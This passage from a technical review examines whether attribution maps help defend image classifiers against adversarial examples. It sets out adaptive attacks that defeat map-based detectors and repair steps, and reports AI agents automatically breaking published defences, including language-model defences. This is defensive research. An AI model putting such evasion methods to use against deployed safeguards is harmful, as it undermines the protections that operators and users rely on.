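If Tang and colleagues are right, a classifier that used only causal features should do better on such tests. Map-guided methods have not yet shown this advantage. DHAT and HICAT still train on PGD attacks with a fixed budget, and their main results come from AutoAttack at the same budget. Testing them on fog, patches and larger perturbations would show whether the map gives any protection that more adversarial training does not.

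## Do the maps show what the attack uses?

If a map marks pixels that an attack doesn't need, a defence that repaints those pixels or concentrates training on them will achieve little. A map can mark such pixels even when the tool that made it works exactly as intended.

### Several sufficient sets in one image

ReX normally returns one sufficient pixel set, but the rest of the image may contain others. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* presents MultEX, an extension of ReX that searches for them. MultEX places a circular window on the image and hides everything outside it. If the visible pixels don't yield the original label, MultEX enlarges the window, then moves it towards areas with higher responsibility. Once the visible pixels yield that label, MultEX discards those that aren't needed to produce it. It runs many such searches and selects up to ten sets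 that do not overlap.

The table gives the results for ResNet50 on three collections of photographs. The last column counts only sets that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence.

| Collection | Images | More than one set | More than one confident set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,923 | 92% | 48% |
| Pascal VOC | 1,449 | 80% | 36% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 84% | 45% |

The median ImageNet picture had three separate sets, and 8% of the pictures had six or more. These counts are minimums, since the search can miss sets. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) had reported more than one confident set in about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. That search divided each picture into a grid of only 49 squares, which may be why it found fewer.

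Some sets are in surprising places. In a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the sets included part of the racket. A third consisted of part of the player's shorts, which produced the label with slightly more confidence than either piece of racket (0.25 compared with 0.23).

Whether this redundancy helps a defender depends on the attack. An attacker who can only cover parts of the image usually has to damage every sufficient set, so three separate sets are safer than one. But an attacker who adds evidence for a wrong label can benefit from redundancy too. Suppose a street sign carries two stickers, and either is enough to make a network label it "toaster". A defence like Februus that repainted only the area with the highest score would remove one sticker, but the other would still produce the wrong label. Similarly, a training penalty that makes a network less sensitive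 to changes within one sufficient set leaves the attacker free to change pixels in the others.

Different designs of network also rely on different pixels. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* compares the highest-ranked set in each image across 15 networks of five designs. The average set covered 5–8% of the image for the ConvNeXt and EVA networks, 10–16% for other vision transformers, 13–14% for ResNets and 23–25% for Inception networks. The sets were often in different places, too. The average overlap between the best networks of each design was 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. A map made with one network is therefore a poor guide to what another relies on. This is a concern for HICAT because its default mask comes from a separate network.

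MultEX also found fewer separate sets for a vision transformer than for ResNet50, while ConvNeXt behaved much like ResNet50. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) proposes studying such differences by removing squares from a sufficient set and counting how many of the smaller sets still produce fairly high confidence. A high count would mean that each square adds some evidence, so removing one lowers confidence only a little.

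### Sufficient pixels and sensitive pixels

Even a complete list of sufficient sets could miss the pixels that an attacker changes. Consider an invented network that looks at three pixels with values between 0 and 1, where the correct label leads the runner-up by

$$\text{lead} = 2\min(1,\,a+b) - 100c .$$

In the clean image, $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, so the lead is 2. The lead stays at 2 if a black mask covers everything except $a$, or everything except $b$. Each of these pixels is therefore a sufficient set, and neither set contains $c$. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, darkening $a$ and $b$ doesn't reduce the lead, because their sum stays well above 1. But brightening $c$ by 8/255 lowers the lead by about 3.1 and changes the label. A map of sufficient pixels would highlight $a$ and $b$ for the defender, whereas a gradient map would highlight $c$.

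Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, tested how far this difference matters in real networks. Their tool, SEAMS, learns a mask that keeps as little of an image as possible while preserving a chosen output $g$. It replaces the remaining pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If $\tilde x$ is the resulting picture, SEAMS minimises

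$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\alpha ,$$

where $A$ is a random crop, rotation or similar change, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the image the mask may keep. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few of the berries, since those are enough. DAVE, a map based on gradients, highlights all of them because each affects the output.

The group then ran PGD on ImageNet pictures but let it change only the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded at 8/255 on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. The first column of figures gives the average probability of the original class on ViT-B/16 when the top 10% of pixels remain and software fills in the rest from their surroundings.

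| Map | Probability with 10% kept, ViT-B/16 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 | Attack success, DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 92.6% | 62.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Input × gradient | 27.5% | 97.5% | 61.2% |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 90.1% | 65.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3% | 92.6% | 56.5% |

SEAMS was best at finding pixels that preserve the label, but attacks on those pixels succeeded least often (tied with SmoothGrad on DeiT-III). Trędowicz and colleagues present the low success rate as a strength because it suggests that the evidence SEAMS selects is more stable. For a defender looking for an attacker's best targets, the low rate is a drawback, and Integrated Gradients would be the better choice. SmoothGrad's pixels preserved very little of the label on ViT-B/16, but attacks on them still succeeded 92.6% of the time.

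The experiment is small. The paper reports a sample of 100 correctly classified images, but its percentages fit totals of 81 and 85 images. If those are the true totals, SEAMS and LeGrad differ by only four images on ViT-B/16.

The attack test also has no control with randomly chosen pixels. With 2,500 pixels to change, PGD might often succeed wherever they are. A random control made a big difference in another of the group's experiments. On a smaller vision transformer, keeping the 10% of pixels that SEAMS ranked highest gave the original class an average probability of 58.8%, while keeping a random 10% gave 51.6%. (Scattered pixels have an advantage in that test, because software can fill the small gaps between them more accurately.)

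A confined attack also doesn't show which pixels an unrestricted attack depends on. To find out, one could attack the whole image, restore the 5% of pixels that each map ranks highest to their clean values, and count how often the correct label returns for each map. This is the repair test from the discussion of causal maps, and it would directly compare how well the maps identify the pixels a defender needs to repair.

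### When protecting one set is enough

A stronger form of sufficiency would be useful against attacks. ReX requires only that a set yield the label when a mask covers everything else. Logic-based explanation methods require the label to hold whatever values the other pixels take. For an attacker with a budget, only values within the budget matter, so we can call a set $S$ secure if

$$N(x') = y \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and } x'_S = x_S .$$

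Every adversarial example within the budget must change at least one pixel in every secure set, because by definition the label would stay correct if all the pixels in any one secure set were unchanged.

Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva described a general two-way link of this kind in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). Suppose an attacker can fool a network that sees three pixels by changing either the third pixel or the first two together. The smallest secure sets are then the smallest sets that include a pixel from each attack: the first and third pixels, or the second and third. Applying the same rule to those two sets gives back the two attacks.

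Kelly and Chockler prove a related result for masked images, that a set of pixels which yields the label whichever other pixels are masked shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. For ordinary sufficient sets, their proof requires the classifier to be monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never takes the label away. Image classifiers are not always monotonic, since revealing a few more pixels of the ladybug image changed its label to newt.

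Shielding every pixel of one secure set would stop all attacks within the budget, even if the image contained other secure sets. But small sets are unlikely to be secure in an ordinary network. Each successful attack in the SEAMS experiment left 95% of the pixels unchanged, so even that large set was not secure. By contrast, if a network is fully robust on an image, no pixel needs shielding, so the empty set is secure. Adversarial training can therefore be seen as a way to shrink the secure sets, though nobody computes them during training.

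Computing them for real photographs would be very hard. Kelly and Chockler prove that checking a set against every partial masking is co-NP-complete, as it is for a single mask. Logic-based tools avoid some of this difficulty by assuming that the model is monotonic or linear.

### Moving the map without changing the label

Defences that inspect incoming images have a further problem, because the attacker controls the image used to make the map. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey call it well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

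For maps based on gradients, calculus explains why. After a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta ,$$

where the matrix $H$ records how quickly the gradient itself changes. If $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient, the output hardly changes, but the map still shifts by $H\delta$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker has a huge number of such directions to choose from.

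In networks with ReLU units, the gradient can also change abruptly. For example, if $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ and the inputs are 0.80 and 0.79, the gradient assigns all the importance to the first input. Raising the second input by 0.02 increases the output only from 0.80 to 0.81, but shifts all the importance to the second input. Masking would give steadier importance scores, because each input by itself produces an output close to 0.8 both before and after the change.

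That is an argument for maps based on interventions, but they aren't immune. The sufficient set for the washbasin gave the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, so a slight change to those pixels might have flipped the label of that masked copy. However, ReX builds its map from many such yes-or-no results, and an attacker would have to flip many of them at once to change the whole map. That should be harder than manipulating a gradient.

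Maps can also disagree when nobody has tampered with the image. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They think many disagreements come from choices that users rarely see, such as the value used for a missing pixel. A defender with two conflicting maps of a suspicious image can't choose between them by asking which method is correct in general, but repainting the region each map marks and running the classifier again would at least show which region affects the label.

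Manipulation is less of a threat to map-guided training, because the defender makes the maps from clean training images and an attacker who appears only after training cannot alter them. Instability could still make training less effective if two nearly identical images produce very different masks.

### Causes inside the network

Even an accurate and stable pixel map might describe the attack at the wrong level. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace some attacks to the way a network stores its features. A layer with $d$ neurons has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If it has to represent more than $d$ features, some must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Write $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction, with length 1. When the network reads feature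 $j$ from the layer's state $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural images never produce.

For example, suppose a layer with two neurons stores "cat" as $(1,0)$, "dog" as $(0,1)$ and "stripes" as $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. The network answers "dog" if the dog reading exceeds the cat reading. The difference between them is

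$$-a_{\text{cat}} + a_{\text{dog}} + 1.4\,a_{\text{stripes}} ,$$

so stripes count as evidence for a dog, only because the network had no room to store them separately. An image of a plain cat has a cat strength of 1 and zeros for the rest. The most efficient attack lowers "cat" to 0.75 and raises "dog" to 0.25 and "stripes" to 0.35. The image still contains three times as much evidence for a cat as for a dog, but the network is on the point of answering "dog". If the stripes had a direction of their own, the attacker would need a change about 40% larger, and would have to make the evidence for a dog equal to the evidence for a cat.

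#### Results from synthetic data

Stevinson and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, where each input value is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They trained simple networks that had to pass this information through a narrow layer. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random directions scored about 0.

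This match is less surprising than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted perturbation is the gradient that an attack like PGD follows. The group's interventions are better evidence. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Robust accuracy fell when they added classes without changing the layer's size.

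The account may also explain why attacks transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. When the features in the training data were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between features led the networks to arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

#### Results from vision transformers

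For photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final classification. They then compared two lists for each successful attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$. With $w_c$ for the direction of class $c$, $z_c$ for its score and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the lists are

$$r_c = w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c\cdot\delta .$$

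The first list gives the attack's effect on each class as predicted from the network's weights alone, and the second gives an estimate of the actual effect. In one example, an attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table gives the average correlation between the two lists at an attack budget of 2/255, excluding the source and target classes.

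| Dataset | One dimension per five classes | One dimension per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The prediction works well when the layer is very narrow. But some of the correlation comes from the network's structure, because every class score depends on the same internal state. With only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, any shift in that state moves all ten scores together in a pattern fixed by the class directions. The result shows that attacks push the state roughly from the source class towards the target, but not that they would have failed without the overlap.

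Ordinary classifiers can also have fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a standard vision transformer has more dimensions than classes, but it may not use them all. The group trained such networks, with 384 dimensions and no added narrow layer, using different amounts of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Between the lowest and highest weight decay, the number of dimensions the networks used fell from about 29 to about six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. With so few classes, interference in the final layer seems to matter little unless something compresses the representation. It may matter more in earlier layers, where the features are harder to identify. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability but is not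 necessary for it.

#### What a pixel map would miss

A pixel map could still be accurate if interference is the cause. It might correctly mark faint stripes on the cat, and restoring those pixels would fix the classification. But the stripes would suggest a dog because of overlap between directions inside the network. The picture doesn't show this overlap, which is the same for every image.

This difference affects where a defender should intervene. A pixel map must be remade for each image, while the overlaps between class directions can be computed once from the network's weights. The overlaps were also similar across vision transformers trained from different random starting points, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. A defender could try to reduce them by giving the features more dimensions or by training the network to separate their directions. Whether a feature is robust would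 then depend partly on how the network stores it, so the same image pattern could be fragile in only some networks.

Maps of internal features would be closer to the cause, but only if they use the right units. CausAdv switches off one filter at a time, but a feature in superposition can be spread across many filters. Removing one filter may weaken several features without eliminating any. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to split a layer's activity into separate features, might provide better units.

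Elimadi used sparse autoencoders to compare the two versions of GPT-2 Small described earlier. On the task of choosing the right name, 1,196 features were active in the adversarially trained version and 1,612 in the ordinary one. The lower count fits the idea that robust networks have less interference for attacks to exploit. However, Elimadi didn't measure the overlap between features, and cites other work in which adversarial training increased the number of features. To test the idea directly on images, researchers could reduce the overlap in an otherwise unchanged classifier and measure its accuracy under AutoAttack.

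## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

An attacker who can change a map without changing the label might also be able to change the label while keeping the map looking normal. Most results for detectors and repair methods come from standard attacks, which are designed to fool an undefended classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack to beat it.

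This test is much harder for the defender. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack shows that the defence fails.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop it by making that gradient useless. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it may leave the classifier as easy to fool as before.

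Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. Both 0.52 and 0.53 become 0.5. A tiny change therefore has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 8/255 to 0.52 gives about 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input then changes by 0.1, about three times as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

Athalye and colleagues describe three common causes of masking, and a way around each:

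- Steps such as rounding have no useful gradient. The attacker can run the step as usual but substitute a smoother function when computing the gradient.
- Random changes to the image make the gradient vary from run to run, so the attacker averages over many runs.
- Long chains of repeated computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can often rewrite the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

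The first of these matters most for repair methods. If a cleaning step $g$ leaves the image nearly unchanged, so that $g(x)\approx x$, then the gradient of the whole defence is roughly that of the classifier $f$ at the cleaned image:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose creators claimed, without a formal proof, that they resisted attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were the adversarial training method from Mądry's group and a close variant of it. The Mądry method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about the usual size.

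They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker has an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.

A badly configured attack can also produce the first sign, which is probably what happened in Debbi's CIFAR-10 tests of CausAdv. Athalye and colleagues don't present their list of signs as complete, so a defence that shows none of them could still be masking its gradients.

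### Pixel deflection

The best-documented failure of a defence that used a map is pixel deflection. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR. They started from two observations. Classifiers tolerate a little random noise, and attacks tend to spread their changes over the whole picture, wherever the object is. They therefore wanted to disturb the background more than the object:

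1. Make a class activation map for each of the network's five most likely labels. Average the five maps, halving the weight from each label to the next, and scale the result so that its highest value is 1.
2. Pick a pixel at random. If the map's value there is $v$, replace the pixel with probability $1-v$, using a random pixel from a small square around it. Repeat this step 100 times.
3. Smooth the image with wavelet denoising, which breaks it into patterns of different sizes and weakens them all slightly, so that the faintest disappear.
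4. Classify the result. The best figures come from a majority vote over ten runs.

Prakash and colleagues averaged the maps for the top five labels because an attacked image's top label is probably wrong, but the right one is often among the next few. The top label's map still gets just over half of the total weight, so the attacker's label influences the average more than any other.

The test used ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table gives accuracy with and without the full defence. The last two columns come from a separate comparison without denoising and show the share of successful attacks undone by replacing pixels. IGSM is a many-step version of FGSM.

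| Attack | No defence | Full defence | Undone without the map | Undone with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.0% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 74.6% |
| IGSM | 14.1% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| C&W | 4.8% | 98.0% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

Accuracy on clean images was 98.9%, so the defence seemed to reduce it very little. However, the map added only between −0.3 and 3.2 points, and nearly all of the benefit came from random replacement.

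Random replacement worked surprisingly well for a method that replaces at most 100 pixels, about 0.2% of a 224 by 224 picture, and leaves nearly all of the attacker's changes in place. The attacks must have been fragile. C&W, whose images tend to lie just past a class boundary, was the easiest to undo. When Prakash and colleagues let FGSM make changes more than twice as large, accuracy under the full defence fell from 81.5% to 70.4%.

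They knew that attackers could get past a cleaning step by computing its gradient, and they chose random replacement partly because it has no gradient. But the attackers in their tests knew only about the classifier, not the defence. They also left out PGD, saying that it did not scale well to large images.

Three months after the paper first appeared online, Athalye and Carlini (2018) published a two-page reply, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran PGD against the complete defence, using a smooth stand-in for the replacement step to compute gradients. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded 97% of the time, counting only those that produced that label in at least nine of ten runs. Unmodified PGD also reduced the accuracy of a denoising network from the same conference to 0%.

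Athalye and Carlini don't describe any step that targets the map, and they probably didn't need one. The map only influences which few pixels the defence replaces, and an attack that survives random replacements should survive them in most places. Their result is strong evidence against cleaning steps that merely hide the gradient, but weak evidence about whether a more accurate map could find a perturbation, because pixel deflection uses its map to protect the object rather than to find the perturbation.

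### Fooling the classifier and the map together

A defence that inspects the map gives the attacker a second goal. Write $f$ for the classifier, $g(x')$ for the map of the altered image, $t$ for the wrong label that the attacker wants and $m$ for a map that would pass as normal. The attacker then looks for an image that achieves both:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\, D\big(g(x'),m\big).$$

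The loss $L$ is small when the classifier outputs $t$, the distance $D$ is small when the map resembles $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If a detector gives each map a suspicion score, the attacker can use that score in place of $D$. Against a repair method like Februus, the attacker needs a map that highlights something harmless.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), who did not develop CausalAdv or DHAT, tested this objective with two networks and four kinds of map on 1,000 ImageNet pictures per network. The attacks produced the chosen label 96–100% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD, which has no second goal. The maps also looked normal. For Mask, which finds the parts of an image whose removal lowers the network's confidence, the overlap between the attacked and clean images' maps was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared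 with 0.21 for ordinary PGD. For a network trained to predict maps directly, the overlap was 0.93, compared with 0.29.

Mask is the most relevant of the four because it intervenes on pixels. Its failure suggests that using interventions doesn't by itself make a map safe. ReX might be harder to fool because it runs many yes-or-no tests, but this is a guess until someone tests it with an attack.

The group then made evading feature squeezing a third goal of the attack. Feature squeezing is a detector that compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image. One of its filters, local smoothing, had caught 98.6% of the attacks on Mask and 99.0% of those on the trained network. After the change it caught 16.5% and 3.4%, and the maps still overlapped with the clean ones by 0.61 and 0.94. Adding a second detector to a map may therefore not help much against an attacker who knows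 about both.

Zhang and colleagues say the problem arises because the explanation map describes only part of what the classifier does. If the map had to highlight whatever produced the label, an attacker couldn't cause a wrong label and also keep the map looking normal. The less faithful the map is, the less these two goals conflict.

### Thirteen broken defences

Defences kept failing even after adaptive testing became common. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one with existing techniques, mostly reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. The original tests had been only partly adaptive, and often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence.

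Some of the recurring mistakes are directly relevant to maps. In several papers, the attack maximised a quantity that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The joint objective has the same problem, because a bad choice of $D$ or $\lambda$ will make the attack fail and the detector look strong. Complicated defences also tended to depend on one or two components, and attacking those was enough to defeat them.

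Tramèr and colleagues found that a particularly effective way to evade detectors is to make the attacked image's internal features match those of a natural image from another class. This threatens detectors that compute an explanation from a late layer. Each of Fidel and colleagues' SHAP signatures is computed from 64 neuron values, which are differentiable even though SHAP values are not. Fidel and colleagues thought the non-differentiable SHAP values would make adaptive attacks difficult, but an attacked car whose 64 neuron values matched those of a real cat would have the cat's signature too. CausAdv has the same weakness one step earlier, at the last convolutional layer, where an attacker would have many more values to match. Nobody seems to have tested how closely an attacker can match them within 8/255.

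Map-guided training is less exposed to such an attacker because the finished classifier has no map to manipulate, so AutoAttack is a reasonable first test. However, Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. If the extra component weakens the attack used in training, the network doesn't learn to resist a strong one.

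### AI agents that break defences

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded was impossible because each defence needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them to write attacks. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half of its clean accuracy. Together the agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%.

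The defences that survived are not necessarily strong. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck on the 51 real implementations. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of them running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. The successes also call for some caution, because the researchers may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

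These results date from 2025, and agents have improved since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested with this kind of search. Passing such a test is not sufficient, because in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) human experts still routinely broke language-model defences that automated attacks had failed to break. For image defences, it would be sensible in late 2026 to distrust any explanation-based detector whose developers have not at least had an agent try to break it.

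### The record of explanation-based detectors

Outside researchers have attacked few of these detectors. The clearest case is Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a 2018 detector for face recognition by Guanhong Tao and colleagues. It is causal in that it intervenes on a network's inputs and internal features. To find the neurons tied to the nose, for example, the researchers swapped noses between photographs and noted which neurons changed. They then kept the nose, replaced the rest of the face, and noted which neurons stayed the same. Neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons. AmI strengthens neurons identified this way, weakens the others, and rejects a photograph if this changes the network's answer.

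*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Carlini attacked only the original network, aiming to have it identify each photograph as a random wrong person with high confidence, and tried again whenever AmI flagged the result. This worked for every photograph with a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. AmI detected none of the final attacks, although it flagged 9.9% of clean photographs.

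The 0% was reached through repeated attempts, with a median of 25. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 3%, so AmI would have rejected the great majority of single attempts. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can make the failed attempts on that copy, but one without a copy would probably set off an alarm before succeeding.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) defended the detector in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They reproduced Carlini's result with the default settings, then changed the number that controls how much AmI strengthens neurons from 60 to 5. AmI then caught all of the examples that had got past it. This is weak evidence that AmI holds against an attacker who knows it, because they chose the new setting after seeing the attack and did not attack the retuned detector. They also give no false-alarm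 rate, so the new setting may catch the attacks only by rejecting many normal photographs as well.

Their other finding is more damaging to AmI. With its default setting, AmI caught 19–66% of the attacks in the original paper, instead of the published 85–98%. They could match the published figures only by choosing a different setting for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack will be used.

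ML-LOO has faced a milder test. Its developers, Yang and colleagues, varied the attacks but did not target the detector. They trained it on C&W attacks of mixed confidence, then tested it on weaker ones that only just changed the label. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 21% of them. A version trained on ordinary C&W attacks caught 14% of FGSM images, compared with 99% when FGSM was in its training data. An attacker could apparently evade it most of the time by adjusting one setting or switching to a cruder attack.

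Yang and colleagues criticise a rival detector, a neural network trained on saliency maps, because an attacker could fool it and the classifier at the same time. The same objection seems to apply to their own detector, ML-LOO. Its scores are differences between network outputs, so an attacker can compute the gradients of those scores.

### Secrecy, cost and guarantees

Defenders' main options are to keep the map secret, make the attack harder to carry out, or prove a limit on what any attack can do.

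The 25 attempts against AmI suggest that secrecy has some value. Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack tuned to one kind of map often fails to fool another, so a defender could use several kinds, or choose one at random for each image. But an attacker can train a substitute classifier by querying the real one, and use it to make substitute maps. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that fail against attackers with full knowledge tend to fail against those with less. They also argue that any serious attacker would allow for the possibility of a defence. Secrecy is best treated as a way to delay attackers, and it delays them longer if the system limits queries and doesn't reveal why it rejected an image.

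Maps make an attack take more computation, but they also add computation for the defender. A simple ML-LOO map takes thousands of runs of the network, and an attack with 100 steps might need a new map at each step. The defender has to make a map for every image that arrives, while the attacker makes maps only for the images under attack. If one image in a hundred carries such an attack, both sides compute the same number of maps. Attackers also need less expertise than they used to. In the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence.

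A guarantee is the most valuable evidence because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. EnsembleSHAP's guarantee proves that the joint objective's two goals conflict, even for an attacker who knows everything about the defence. But it is useful only against patches, and most attacks in this section spread faint changes over the whole image.

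## Does an explanation add anything once adversarial training is held fixed?

Map-guided training leaves no map for an attacker to manipulate afterwards, but its benefits are hard to measure. Researchers often add both an explanation term and adversarial training, then compare the result with a network that had neither. Adversarial training alone can raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about zero to nearly 50%, so the combined method could look impressive even if the explanation did nothing. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers have to keep the adversarial training the same and change only the explanation.

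### The four losses of EGAT

Explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, is a useful case because they also tested it without one of its explanation terms. (They are not the team that penalised changes in Integrated Gradients maps in 2019.) The training loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} + L_{\mathrm{egl}} + L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

- The classification loss $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image.
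- The adversarial loss is $L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')) + 0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2$, where PGD produces $x'$ and $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map. The first part keeps the output stable under attack, much as TRADES does, and the second keeps the map stable.
- The alignment loss $L_{\mathrm{egl}}$ pulls the map $\Phi(x)$ towards a reference mask $M(x)$.
- The regulariser $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ blends two training images of the same class. It asks for the right label and for a map that is the matching blend of the two images' maps. It also penalises large values in the map.

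The reference mask is a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues chose it because it needs no human labelling and tends to bring out the edges of objects. But the mask is highest at bright pixels, whatever they show. In a picture of a black dog on snow, the alignment loss trains the network to attend to the snow. The mask contains no information about what caused the network's answer or where the object is.

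The group also offers a theoretical argument. Take two pictures of the same object whose backgrounds differ by $\Delta$. Then

$$\|f(x_2)-f(x_1)\| \le \|\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}} f(x_1)\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where $\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the gradient with respect to the background pixels and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. They conclude that EGAT is provably more stable than standard adversarial training. The inequality does show that a network with small background gradients and a small $\kappa$ is stable, but not that EGAT produces such a network. It also treats the explanation map as if it were the gradient, whereas EGAT uses Grad-CAM.

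### What the ablation shows

Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on eight datasets. Four contain everyday photographs in five classes (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007), and four contain pictures of animals from camera traps at different locations. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet images. The main attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255. They also tried FGSM, a momentum version of FGSM, and an attack that edits images with a generative model. They did not try AutoAttack.

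EGAT classified attacked images far more accurately than the other methods. Across the eight datasets, it averaged 56.5%, compared with 23.8% for the next best method and 13.1% for ordinary training. On LabelMe, it scored 55.7% and the next best method 7.3%. Chen and colleagues report a 37% gain in accuracy under attack with 16% more training time, but they don't say which method they are comparing EGAT with. It is almost certainly not ordinary training, because generating PGD attacks multiplies the computation.

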